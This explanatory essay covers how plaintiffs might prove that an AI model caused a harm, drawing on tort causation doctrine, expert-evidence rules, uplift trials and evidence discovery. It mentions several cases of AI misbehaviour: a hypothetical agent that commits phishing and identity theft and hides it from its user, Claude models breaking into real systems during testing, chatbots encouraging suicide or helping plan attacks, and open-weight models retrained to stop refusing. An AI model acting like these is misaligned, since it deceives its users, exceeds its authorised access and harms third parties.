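# Proving that an AI model caused a harm: evaluation and uplift evidence in litigation

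## What a plaintiff must prove and what AI evaluations measure

People who suffer harm after someone has used an artificial intelligence (AI) model sometimes sue the company that built it. To win in a United States court, they must prove causation, which means roughly that the company's wrongful conduct, or a fault in its product, made the difference. This is hard to prove for a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because it mostly produces text. A person decides whether to act on that text and could often have found something similar elsewhere. Researchers already run structured tests, called AI evaluations, of what AI models can do and how they tend to behave, and a plaintiff or a developer might well want to present the results to a jury. How much a test helps depends on what it measures and which part of the case it has to support.

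Two disputes, one real and one invented, show how much the causal question can vary. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a 2026 lawsuit in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more similar suits against OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, on 16 October. In the invented case, a man who has already decided to release a poison in a railway station asks a model for help with his plan. He carries it out, and an injured commuter sues the model's developer.

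Both the mother and the commuter must show what the model changed. In the mother's case, the question is whether the conversations changed what her daughter decided to do, or whether she would have died anyway. Any information the model gave her is probably irrelevant. The commuter's attacker had made up his mind before he opened the chatbot, so the question there is whether he could have done the same thing with a search engine and some patience.

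### The elements of the claim

Both plaintiffs would probably sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs, which gives them two main routes. One is negligence. A model jury instruction from Massachusetts, *General Negligence and Causation* (2025), divides that claim into a duty of care that the defendant owed the plaintiff, a failure to use reasonable care (breach), a causal link between that failure and the injury, and the extent of the resulting damage.

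The other route is product liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* explains that a person hurt by a defective product can recover from its commercial seller without proving that the seller was careless. She must instead prove a defect, and she must first persuade the court that a chatbot is a product. California's pattern jury instructions describe several kinds of defect. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), a design is defective if the product performed less safely than an ordinary consumer would have expected when it was used as intended or misused in a way the maker could reasonably have foreseen. The council's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025) covers failure to warn of risks that the maker knew of, or could have known of from generally accepted science, when it supplied the product.

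The plaintiff must prove causation on either route, usually under the but-for test, which requires that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. The Massachusetts instruction avoids the legal phrase because its drafters thought it might confuse jurors. It instead has jurors ask whether the same harm would have happened without the defendant's negligence. If it would have, the negligence was not a cause, no matter how serious it was.

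A claim over a real defect can fail if the harm would have happened without the defect. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a driver blamed her broken ankles on a flaw in her car's design, and the manufacturer offered substantial evidence that the collision would have broken them anyway. California's Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have given the jury a specific instruction on that theory. An AI developer can likewise concede, at least for argument's sake, that its chatbot lacked a sensible safeguard and still argue that the safeguard would not have prevented the harm.

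The but-for test is easier on plaintiffs in another respect, since a harm can have any number of but-for causes. The negligence need not be the only cause or even the largest one, and under the Massachusetts instruction it is enough that it made the injury worse. So a developer does not escape merely by pointing to the daughter's depression or the attacker's malice. Those can be causes too. (Whether the harm was also a foreseeable result of the negligence is a further requirement, and a troublesome one where a human decision comes in between.)

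California jurors instead ask whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed and that was more than remote or trivial. The official guidance in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025) treats this as including the but-for test, and the two usually give the same answer. They differ when independent forces operate at the same time and each would have been enough alone to cause the harm, as when two fires merge and burn down a house. Either fire can be a substantial factor even though neither is a but-for cause. This exception covers only forces that were actually at work, so it doesn't extend to a website that the attacker could have consulted but never did. The website is still relevant to the but-for question of what he would have done without the model.

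### How much proof, and of what

A plaintiff must show that each element of her claim is more likely true than not, meaning a probability above 50 per cent. American lawyers call this standard the preponderance of the evidence, and Commonwealth lawyers call it the balance of probabilities. California's guidance quotes *Leyva v. Garcia* (2018) for the rule that a mere possibility of causation is not enough, and that the judge must direct a verdict for the defendant if the probabilities are at best evenly balanced.

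The effect is close to all or nothing. If jurors think there is a 55 per cent chance that the daughter would have lived had the chatbot behaved properly, they find causation. At 45 per cent they do not, even though losing a 45 per cent chance of survival is a serious loss.

This standard does not require an experiment. The same California guidance quotes an older formula under which causation is "incapable of mathematical proof" and jurors may draw on their ordinary experience of which events tend to follow from others. A transcript in which a chatbot urges a frightened teenager towards a method might persuade a jury without statistics. But the guidance also quotes *Webster v. Claremont Yoga* (2018), where the court said that a plaintiff needs expert testimony when the causal issue is too complex for common experience. A plaintiff would probably need such testimony to show how a particular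 model would have answered with a different safeguard, or how much a model helps a novice plan something technical.

In cases about drugs and chemicals, courts distinguish general causation, which is whether a substance can cause a certain kind of harm, from specific causation, which is whether it caused the plaintiff's harm. The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter in the reference manual on science written for federal judges, illustrates both. Parents who blamed the anti-nausea drug Bendectin for their children's birth defects lost on general causation. A federal appeals court upheld judgment against them because their experts had not reliably shown that the drug causes such defects in anyone.

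In *Stephens v. Union Pacific Railroad* (2019), the plaintiff lacked evidence about his own exposure. He had mesothelioma, a cancer, and attributed it to asbestos fibres that his father had brought home on his work clothes. His experts had no information about how much asbestos the father was exposed to at work, or how much, if any, had reached the son. Without that information, they could not say that the exposure had contributed to his illness, and he lost before trial.

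Courts developed the distinction between general and specific causation for toxic substances. A court hearing a chatbot case may or may not adopt it, but it is still a useful way to sort the evidence. General causation covers whether a model can give a novice real help with a chemical attack, and whether conversations with a chatbot can push a person in distress towards suicide. A plaintiff must separately prove that the model helped this attacker, or that the chatbot pushed this young woman towards suicide.

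### What an AI evaluation measures

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The term covers several different kinds of test, and a lawyer who treats them as interchangeable will make mistakes.

Tests of ability give the model tasks and score the results. A tester might ask it several hundred questions about laboratory chemistry, or have it attack a practice computer network, and count the successes. A model can fail a task with one prompt and succeed with another, so good testers try different prompts, supply tools or even train the model further to bring out its full ability, a process called elicitation. The score is therefore an estimate of the most the model can do when skilled people try hard to get the best results from it. The user in a lawsuit may have had much less skill or made less effort.

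Tests of tendency measure how a model behaves when it could respond in more than one way. Testers could write a set of conversations in which a simulated user sounds more and more hopeless, run each one many times because the replies vary, and calculate the rates at which the model suggests a crisis line and goes along with the user's plans. An ability score can't replace this kind of test, because a model may be able to write something cruel but almost never do so. The main weakness of these tests is that the conversations may not resemble real ones. For example, a model that behaves well in a five-message test might behave worse in a conversation of five hundred messages.

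In an uplift trial, experimenters randomly assign people to work on a task with or without an AI model, then compare how the groups do. Uplift is how much the model improves people's success compared with a stated alternative, called the baseline. For example, if 30 of 100 participants finish the task with the model and 20 of 100 finish it with internet search alone, the uplift over search is ten percentage points. Against a different baseline, such as a rival company's model, the uplift might be zero.

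### Which element each kind of test can support

Ability tests are most useful for assessing foreseeability, meaning what the developer knew or should have known. If a company's own testers found before release that a model could guide a beginner through a dangerous procedure, the company will struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. Under the Massachusetts instruction, the plaintiff must show that the defendant could have foreseen a risk of that type of harm, but not the precise way the injury happened. Tests the company never ran can also matter. In California, what a manufacturer "should have known" includes a duty to inspect and test its product, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1221. Negligence*.

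An evaluation that the plaintiff's expert runs two years after the injury cannot prove what the developer knew at release, though it may suggest what an earlier test would have found. A developer could also argue that test results should face the same limits that Massachusetts places on evidence of earlier incidents, particularly where the test prompts look little like the conversation at issue. Jurors there may use earlier incidents only to decide whether the defendant knew or should have known of a danger, and only if those incidents were substantially similar to the one in the case.

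Tendency tests are more useful on the question of breach. Jurors weigh how likely and how serious the harm was against the burden of preventing it. Testing the model with and without a safeguard provides part of the evidence for that comparison. If an inexpensive filter would have cut the rate of dangerous replies from one in ten to one in a thousand (these figures are also invented), leaving it out looks careless. If the filter would also have blocked half of all harmless medical questions, the company has a stronger defense for leaving it out.

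The same rates are relevant to whether a product is defective. Under the consumer expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A tendency test measures only how the product behaves. It can establish, for example, that a chatbot encouraged self-harm in 2 per cent of simulated crises, but the jury decides whether ordinary consumers would expect a lower rate.

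The temptation to over-read a test is greatest on causation. A high ability score shows only what a model can do. A model might answer nine out of ten hard chemistry questions correctly, even though the attacker's chat history contains only questions about train times. The commuter would then be in roughly the same position as the plaintiff in *Stephens*, with a hazard that can do harm but no evidence of how much of it reached the person in the case.

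Ability tests may help defendants more than plaintiffs on causation. If a model cannot perform a step of the attack under any prompt or with any tool, its help with that step did not make the difference, and a claim that rests on that step fails. A high score shows only that the plaintiff's claim is possible. A defendant who relies on a low score must show that its testers tried hard to elicit the ability, because the score may reflect careless testing.

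Uplift trials come closest to answering the but-for question because they compare outcomes with and without the model. But they measure an average effect across volunteers, who may differ from the attacker in skill and persistence, so they are primarily evidence of general causation. They also suit the commuter's case much better than the mother's. Experimenters can measure whether people complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, but they could not ethically assign people in despair to a chatbot that might encourage suicide. The mother would have to rely on the record of the conversations and on tests of how the model tends to respond to someone in her daughter's position.

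### The rule for expert testimony

Evaluation results will usually reach a jury through an expert witness, and a judge screens that testimony first. In federal court the governing provision is Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Under the text in force since December 2023, printed in the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), a witness may qualify as an expert through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The party calling the witness must then show the court that four things are more likely than not:

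1. the witness's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
2. the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
3. it comes from reliable principles and methods;
4. the opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the case.

The 2023 amendment added the words "more likely than not" to the rule, but the standard is older. The reporter to the committee that drafted the change explains in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024) that many courts had been letting juries weigh defects in an expert's data or in how the expert applied a method. The committee wanted judges to decide those points. It also reworded the fourth requirement so that judges would examine the opinion itself and exclude it if it goes beyond what the method can support.

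Behind the rule stands *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Bendectin litigation, in which the Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for keeping unreliable scientific testimony out. The Court listed five factors for them to consider:

- whether anyone can test the technique or theory, or has done so;
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential rate of error;
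- whether there are standards and controls for its use, and whether practitioners maintain them;
- how far the relevant scientific community accepts it.

This checklist is flexible. The drafters' note from 2000, printed beneath the rule in the U.S. Code, describes the factors as neither exclusive nor decisive. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the judge's screening duty to all experts, including engineers. The note also says that judges reject expert testimony only in exceptional cases, but it was describing case law as of 2000, and the 2023 amendment favors stricter screening.

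The "more likely than not" standard therefore applies twice in a case. The judge uses it to decide whether the expert's method is reliable, and the jury uses it to decide whether the defendant caused the harm. According to an appeals court decision quoted in the 2000 note, the reliability requirement is the lower of the two, because the party offering the expert need not convince the judge that the expert is right. An evaluation could easily satisfy Rule 702 and still leave the plaintiff far from proving causation.

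Many state courts use other tests, and most of the differences go back to *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court excluded polygraph evidence because scientists did not generally accept it. New York still follows *Frye*. Aguiar's *An Analysis of the Frye Standard* quotes a New York ruling that the trial judge decides whether scientists have reached a consensus that a method is reliable, rather than whether it is reliable.

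LexVisio's *The States of Daubert After Florida* (2019) counted five states that kept *Frye* or a version of it, and about 16 with modified forms of *Daubert*. Those figures are old and rough. The five don't include Maryland, which kept its own *Frye*-based test until a 2020 decision that Crowell & Moring's *Maryland Joins "Supermajority" of States Adopting Daubert Standard* (2020) describes.

California is harder to classify, which matters because the three suits of October 2026 are in a San Francisco state court. LexVisio lists it among the modified *Daubert* states, but ALFA International, a network of law firms, does not count it as a *Daubert* state of any kind. ALFA says California judges ask whether a method is generally accepted, and otherwise check only that the expert has relied on the kind of material that experts in the field reasonably use.

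## The choice of comparison in a causation claim against a model developer

The but-for test asks what would have happened without the defendant's conduct. When that conduct is releasing an AI model, there are several possible alternatives to consider. The attacker in the railway station might have had no AI and relied on a search engine. He might have used a rival company's chatbot, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run because its developer has published the numbers that make it work. Or he might have used the same chatbot with a safeguard that its developer left out.

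Suppose researchers give four groups of 100 volunteers the same task, a harmless stand-in for one step of the attack. Everyone has a search engine, and three of the groups also have a model. The results below are invented.

| What the group had | Share who succeeded | Uplift from the defendant's model over this baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, no AI | 5% | 12 percentage points |
| Rival model | 16% | 1 percentage point |
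| Defendant's model with the safeguard | 8% | 9 percentage points |
| Defendant's model as released | 17% | – |

If the commuter's complaint is that the developer left out the safeguard, the figure to start from is nine points. The 12-point figure, which the commuter's lawyer would prefer the jury to hear, and the one-point figure, which the developer's lawyer would prefer, are also correct.

### Removing only the wrongful part

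The choice of comparison follows from a requirement that scholars call tortious-aspect causation. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan explains that a plaintiff must show that the injury resulted from the aspect of the defendant's conduct that made it unreasonably risky. It is not enough that the defendant was careless and that its conduct as a whole led to the harm. So a court has to imagine the same events with only the careless part removed.

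Courts routinely do this with cars. The driver in *Soule*, as the Supreme Court of California recounts, blamed a poor weld for the collapse of her wheel and argued that the frame's design should have stopped the wheel from moving backwards towards her feet. The comparison was with the same collision in a car without those flaws, rather than with having no car, even though she would not have been in the collision without one.

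The baseline therefore depends on what the plaintiff says the developer did wrong. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example in which a company releases a system without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it and without reasonably effective safeguards. A criminal then uses it to write a damaging computer worm. Causation is easy to show in this example because it assumes that the criminal would have failed without access to the system, and also with access to a version that had the safeguards. In the invented trial, the two comparisons give different answers because a person without access to the defendant's model can still use the rival's.

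This matters if the commuter argues that the developer should never have released the model. Scholars disagree about whether a court would consider that argument. In *The case for AI liability* (2025), the law professor Gabriel Weil expects courts to focus narrowly on whether the company followed established safety practices. He compares this to a road accident, where courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Ramakrishnan thinks release itself can be negligent. He cites a Pennsylvania decision, *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), under which a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

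If Ramakrishnan is right, the commuter can make the more serious accusation, but that claim may be harder to win. The court would imagine the world without the defendant's model but with everything else unchanged, including the rival. If the attacker would have used the rival's chatbot instead, her nine points shrink to one. Strict liability for releasing a model, under which the developer pays even if it took every reasonable precaution, probably has the same drawback. She would no longer have to identify a careless act, but would still have to show that the release made a difference.

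The order of the baselines can be different in a suicide case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) covers OpenAI's defence to a suit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California. The company pointed to his statement that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT. It also said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

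The point about his history suggests comparing what happened with a world in which he never used a chatbot. But if the wrong was that the chatbot behaved badly, the right comparison is with one that behaved well. A well-behaved chatbot might have persuaded him to talk to his parents, so the effect could be larger in that comparison than in one with no AI. His parents would still have to convince a court that the company owed him that help, since tort law does not generally require strangers to rescue each other.

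### Weil's objection to negligence claims

According to Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that tortious-aspect causation will make it hard to hold AI developers liable in negligence. Suppose a chatbot gives a user physically harmful advice, and she proves that a careful company would have tested the chatbot more before release. She must then prove that more testing would have prevented the harm. To do so, she must show that the tests would have revealed the fault, and that the company would then have either held the model back or fixed it in a way that worked in her conversation. This may be very hard to prove, because nobody can trace the harmful advice through the model's inner workings to the missing test.

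Multiplying the probabilities can weaken her case, because the chain as a whole can be unlikely even when each step is more likely than not. If each of the three steps has a 75 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all of them hold is about 42 per cent (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). Jurors seldom multiply like this, but a defence expert could suggest it.

In another of Weil's examples, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent does this by sending phishing emails and stealing people's identities, which it hides from the user. Under current Rhode Island law, he writes, the victims would have to prove that the developer failed to take a specific precaution that would have prevented the injury. That may be impossible. Rhode Island's SB 358, a bill Weil helped design, would make the developer liable without such proof. It would not help the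 commuter, however, because it covers only misconduct that the user neither intended nor could reasonably have foreseen.

Weil's objection is most persuasive when the plaintiff's only complaint is a lack of testing. If the plaintiff can identify a particular safeguard that the company should have installed even without more testing, she doesn't have to prove what more tests would have revealed or how the company would have reacted. She only has to prove that the safeguard would have worked.

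Raine's parents have tried something like this. They allege that OpenAI's guidelines once required ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm, and that the company dropped the instruction five days before it launched GPT-4o, the model at issue, in May 2024. If they prove that, they can use the company's own earlier rule as their baseline, and nobody has to guess what extra testing might have led to. They would still have to show that the old rule would have kept their son alive, which is far from obvious, since a flat refusal might have left him more alone.

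Under English law, a developer also could not answer the testing claim by saying that it would have released the model even if it had known from the tests that the model was unreasonably dangerous. The reasoning comes from *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), in which a doctor failed to attend a child with breathing difficulties and argued that she would not have put a tube in his airway even if she had come. The House of Lords accepted that a defendant cannot escape liability by showing that it would have gone on to commit a second breach. The hospital still won, because leaving the tube out would have been acceptable practice.

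Ramakrishnan answers more broadly that courts often relax the requirements for proving causation when the ordinary rules would exclude a whole category of plausible claims.

### What a trial against internet search can establish

The standard uplift trial compares a model with internet search. In the invented example, this comparison gives an uplift of 12 points, which overstates the nine-point effect of the missing safeguard by a third. The other three points are successes that a careful developer's model would also have made possible. Reasonable care does not require a model that is useless to criminals, so the commuter cannot recover damages for help that the developer could have given without negligence.

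A trial that compares the released model with search is still useful, because it usually sets an upper limit on the released model's uplift over a safeguarded one. People with the safeguarded model also have a search engine, so as a group they should do at least as well as people with search alone, unless the model wastes their time or misleads them. If a well-run trial finds no uplift over search, a claim that the released model supplied useful know-how is hard to sustain on any of these baselines. A large uplift over search is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it.

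The nine-point figure also has a weakness, because it depends on the assumption that volunteers who met a refusal carried on with the safeguarded chatbot and a search engine. A real attacker can switch to another chatbot. If half of the volunteers in that group had switched to the rival and then done as well as the rival's own users, the group's success rate would have risen from 8 to 12 per cent, and the uplift over the safeguarded model would have fallen from nine points to five. If all of them had switched, the uplift would have fallen to one point.

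An expert can choose the right baseline and still run the wrong experiment. The group using the safeguarded model needs to be free to do whatever a frustrated attacker would have done at the time, and it may be hard to get volunteers to try as hard as the attacker would have.

### The defence that the same help was available elsewhere

Developers already make this argument in public. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the accused, Phoenix Ikner, on which gun and ammunition to use and on what place and time would allow the most victims. The widow of one victim sued OpenAI in May 2026. A company spokesman replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find across public sources on the internet, and that it had not encouraged anything illegal or harmful.

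That was a statement to reporters. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes OpenAI's arguments for asking a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting. The company said it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack. Those are mainly points about foreseeability and duty, and OpenAI could win on them without the court reaching the question of other sources.

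If a court did reach the issue, it would have to decide under the but-for test whether the gunman would have found the information without the chatbot. The fact that the information is public shows only that he could have. Useful evidence would include his search history before he turned to the chatbot, any accounts with other AI companies and any sign of how easily he gave up on things. The defence is strong if the model supplied a single fact, such as which ammunition fits a particular gun. It is much weaker if the model pulled together scattered material, chose between options or corrected his mistakes, because he would have had to do that work himself as well as find the facts.

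The alternative must also have existed when the attacker needed it. A search engine or an open-weight model that appeared a year after the attack is irrelevant. An expert can easily make the mistake of using a later model for the comparison, since models improve quickly and the ones on the market at trial are the easiest to test. An open-weight model may also require hardware and know-how that the attacker lacked.

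The commuter might reply that if the attacker had needed another month without the model, he would have struck on a different day, when she was not in the station. That would satisfy a literal reading of the but-for test, even if some attack was certain.

Courts are wary of this kind of reasoning. In *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough* (1899), a tree fell on a speeding streetcar. At a lawful speed, the car would have been somewhere else when the tree fell. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court refused to hold the speeding against the driver, because it had not made a falling tree any more likely to hit him. The date of an inevitable attack could be the same kind of coincidence. A month's delay would matter more if the police were already looking for the man and would probably have caught him in that time.

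### Multiple sufficient causes and the substantial factor test

A plaintiff can use the rule for the two merging fires, known as multiple sufficient causes, against a developer who points to a rival if the attacker used both companies' chatbots and each gave him everything he needed. Neither company can then excuse itself by blaming the other. If he used only the defendant's chatbot, the rule doesn't apply, because the rival's chatbot played no part in the harm.

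Oddly, this leaves a developer better off if the attacker ignored the rival's chatbot than if he consulted it and got the same answer. A plaintiff could respond with the textbook case of a man shot dead before he drinks a glass of poison. The gunman caused the death, even though the poison would have killed the man shortly afterwards. It is hard to say whether a court would accept the comparison, because somebody had already poured the poison, whereas a chatbot the attacker never used contributed nothing to the attack.

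California's substantial factor test may seem more promising, since a jury could easily think that a chatbot that helped to plan an attack played a substantial part in it. The leading case is *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), in which the parents of Damechie Mitchell, a 12-year-old, sued after he drowned in a lake. The jury found the defendants negligent but decided that their negligence was not a "proximate cause" of the death. The trial judge had refused the parents' request for a substantial factor instruction, and the Supreme Court of California agreed with a lower court that the refusal was a mistake. Justice Kennard dissented, objecting that the majority had thrown out a proximate cause instruction that courts had used for some 50 years and that embodied settled law.

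*Mitchell* did not abolish the but-for test, although the instruction it rejected defined a cause as something "without which the injury would not have occurred". The majority was worried that the word "proximate" would lead jurors to look for whatever was closest to the death in time and space. The Judicial Council of California cites *Mitchell* for the point that the substantial factor test includes the but-for test. Its own instruction has an optional sentence under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. A developer arguing that a search engine or a rival's model would have led to the same harm would ask the judge to read that sentence to the jury.

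Elsewhere the test is losing support. The first two versions of the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, included it, but the third dropped it (Chicago Daily Law Bulletin, 2021). In *Doull v. Foster*, a medical malpractice case, the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts (2021) followed the third Restatement. It called the substantial factor test unnecessarily confusing and adopted the but-for test for most cases, including those with several alleged causes. The court made an exception for toxic substances (Creedon and Gazda, 2021, *Goodbye Substantial Contributing Factor*).

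In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), the Supreme Court of California set out a special rule for asbestos cases. A cancer patient need only show that exposure to the defendant's product was a substantial factor in contributing to the *risk* of cancer, and does not have to prove which fibres started the disease. A plaintiff might try to describe months of conversation with a chatbot as a similar toxic exposure. The comparison is weak where logs survive, because they record which model produced which output, and asbestos fibres leave no such record. It is somewhat stronger for open-weight models. Ramakrishnan notes that victims of a cyberattack will often struggle to show that the attacker used a particular open-weight model, whereas a company that runs the model on its own systems can log its use.

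### Material contribution in England and Canada

English and Canadian courts sometimes accept proof that the defendant made a material contribution to the harm, which may seem to avoid the choice of a baseline. The doctrine comes from *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), in which a steelworker developed a lung disease from silica dust. Some of the dust came from grinding machines whose extraction equipment his employer had neglected, and the rest came from a hammer that nobody then knew how to make safe. The House of Lords held the employer liable because dust from the grinding machines had made a material, meaning more than negligible, contribution to the disease.

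Under *Bonnington*, courts still separate the careless part of the employer's conduct from the innocent part. In a chatbot case, the messages that a careful company's model would have sent anyway are the innocent part, like the dust from the hammer. The doctrine also suits harms that build up gradually, and English courts have struggled with how far to extend it to a single event, such as a poisoning, that either happens or doesn't. The mother's case may fit better than the commuter's because she can argue that months of bad replies and an existing depression together wore her daughter down, but she faces the difficulty that a suicide is also a single event.

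*Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002) goes further. Workers with mesothelioma had breathed asbestos negligently released by more than one employer, and scientists could not determine which exposure was responsible. The House of Lords held that it was enough for each employer to have materially increased the risk. The nearest AI equivalent would be a case in which an attacker got dangerous help from several careless companies and destroyed the evidence of which help he used. English courts treat *Fairchild* as a narrow exception, so even the victim of such an attack could not count on it.

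The Supreme Court of Canada set strict conditions for claims based on contribution to risk in *Clements v. Clements* (2012). A man was riding an overloaded motorcycle too fast in the wet, with his wife behind him, when a nail fell out of the rear tyre and they crashed. Experts could not establish whether he would have kept control at a proper speed and load. The court held that the but-for test remains the rule. A plaintiff may rely on a contribution to risk only if she proves that two or more wrongdoers between them caused the harm, and cannot, through no fault of her own, show which one did.

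A case involving one careless rider and a nail does not meet those conditions, nor does a case involving one careless developer and a lawful search engine. But the court also said the but-for test does not require scientific precision, and it ordered a new trial because the trial judge had demanded it. That part of the decision may be more useful to plaintiffs suing an AI company, since they will rarely have a perfect experiment to offer.

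### Marginal risk

People who debate AI policy, especially whether developers should publish model weights, often ask about marginal risk, the extra danger that a release adds to what existing technology already makes possible. That question is sensible for a regulator, who has to decide about a release in advance and consider everyone who might use the model. In the invented trial, the defendant's model adds one point to what the rival already offers, so a regulator could reasonably conclude that banning it would achieve little.

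A court asks whether a particular wrongful act caused a particular past injury. A model can therefore have a low marginal risk and still have caused the harm in the legal sense, if the attacker in the case would have given up after a refusal. Conversely, a new model far more capable than anything else on the market may add a great deal of risk even with every reasonable safeguard in place. If it then helps an attacker, a negligence claim fails because the developer did nothing careless.

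When several companies are careless at once, each can use the others' models as the comparison and report that its own adds almost no marginal risk. In the invented trial, the defendant and the rival could both do this, although either model helps people far more than a search engine does and more than triples an attacker's chance of success. The but-for test can produce the same result in court. It is unsettled whether a judge would let a developer rely on help that a rival would have given only because the rival was careless too. If the judge refused, the comparison would have to be with a rival that also had a proper safeguard, and the developer would lose much of the benefit of this defence.

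## Reconstructing what the model said and re-running it

An expert comparing a chatbot as released with the same chatbot plus a safeguard needs the version that was running on the day and a record of the conversation. Either may be gone by trial. The commuter's lawyers have to establish which model and version the attacker used, what he asked it, what it replied and what he did next.

### The records for each link

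A developer can change an AI system without changing the name on the screen, so the name alone does not identify which model answered. The developer can change the weights (the model's underlying numbers), the system prompt (standing instructions that users normally never see), the filters that check messages, and the memory that carries notes over from earlier conversations. The developer's deployment records and server logs are the best evidence of which combination of these was in use at a given minute.

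*Founding The Domain of AI Forensics* (Baggili and Behzadan, 2019), an early attempt to define the field, suggested hashing to check that a model is authentic. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one number in the file almost certainly changes the code. If the developer recorded a hash of the weights file at release, an expert can confirm years later that she has the same weights. She still needs other records for the system prompt and the filters, which are not part of that file.

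The developer's log is usually the fullest record of the conversation. The user's account history or phone may hold most of the same text, but probably not the system prompt or the notes that the memory feature added. Screenshots are weaker evidence because they leave out whatever came before and are easy to fake. The mother may well have her daughter's phone, but the commuter has no access to the attacker's account and will depend on the police or the developer.

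Evidence of what the person did after the conversation mostly comes from outside the AI company, in receipts, search history, location data and witnesses' memories. The order of events matters. If the attacker bought his equipment on Monday and first asked the chatbot about it on Tuesday, the chatbot did not prompt the purchase.

When a developer retires a model, the public can no longer use it, but the company may still hold the weights. The company could then object that running the old model is infeasible or too expensive. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) anticipate this argument in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*. If the weights are gone, nobody can re-run the conversation on the original model. If the logs were deleted but the model still runs, nobody knows what inputs to give it. An expert can then only try typical questions, and the answers are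 evidence of how the model tends to behave.

Copies of an open-weight model are likely to still exist, but the developer will have no log of its private use. If the attacker ran it on a laptop and then wiped the laptop, there may be no sign that he used a model at all. Even if the police recover the weights, someone may have retrained them to stop the model refusing requests. The original developer will then say that this is not the model it released.

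Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers lost electronic records in federal court. It applies only if a party should have kept the record because litigation was under way or foreseeable, the party did not take reasonable steps to keep it, and the record cannot be replaced. The judge may then order measures to repair the damage to the other side's case, but may tell jurors to presume that the record was unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. A developer that deleted logs on a routine schedule before anyone complained has probably not broken this rule. A family therefore has good reason to send a written preservation demand early, and to have it cover the model version, system prompt and memory notes as well as the chats.

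A search can miss records that exist. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems, and found three incidents. In August 2026, while gathering files for an outside reviewer, it found transcripts that the scan had missed, and these contained a fourth. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Although these records came largely from internal testing and training, a plaintiff could cite the searches against a developer who claims that it cannot search its logs or that one search was conclusive.

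### Getting access from the developer

The defendant holds most of this evidence. Cen and colleagues list seven things that AI companies have and their opponents usually lack: the model, its data, internal documentation, usage logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. They think the last three get too little attention. Even if a court orders a company to hand over its model, the model is of little use to a family whose expert cannot afford to run it.

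Cen and colleagues also describe a circular problem that can end a case before trial. The developer says that the plaintiff has not justified her request for evidence, but she cannot justify it without seeing that evidence. They call this the privatization of proof.

Their clearest examples are criminal cases about TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly DNA evidence points to a suspect. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), the defendant asked for its source code. The California Court of Appeal refused. It reasoned that the defense already understood the method, which the developer had described in patents and articles, and could assess the program using expert testimony and published studies. Much of that evidence came from the developer.

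In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court granted access, noting that the developer had written six of the seven studies. The defence also had a precedent in FST, another DNA program based on the same method. An audit of FST's code had found that it left out some of the weaker genetic data. This was not apparent from the published method, and it turned out to overstate the likelihood of guilt. Outsiders had that code only because a judge in an earlier case had ordered its release.

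Courts rarely order disclosure as the court in *Pickett* did. Cen and colleagues surveyed all 24 TrueAllele proceedings in which the parties fought over source code, and found that courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. Disclosure may be more likely in chatbot cases. TrueAllele's developer was not a party in *Chubbs* or *Pickett*, whereas the developer is the defendant in an injury suit, and civil procedure generally gives parties wider access to each other's evidence than criminal procedure does.

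The commuter needs someone to run the right model with the right settings, which the developer can allow without giving away the weights. She does not need to read any code either. Cen and colleagues similarly argue that one kind of access can often replace another, and they build this idea into a three-part test for judges.

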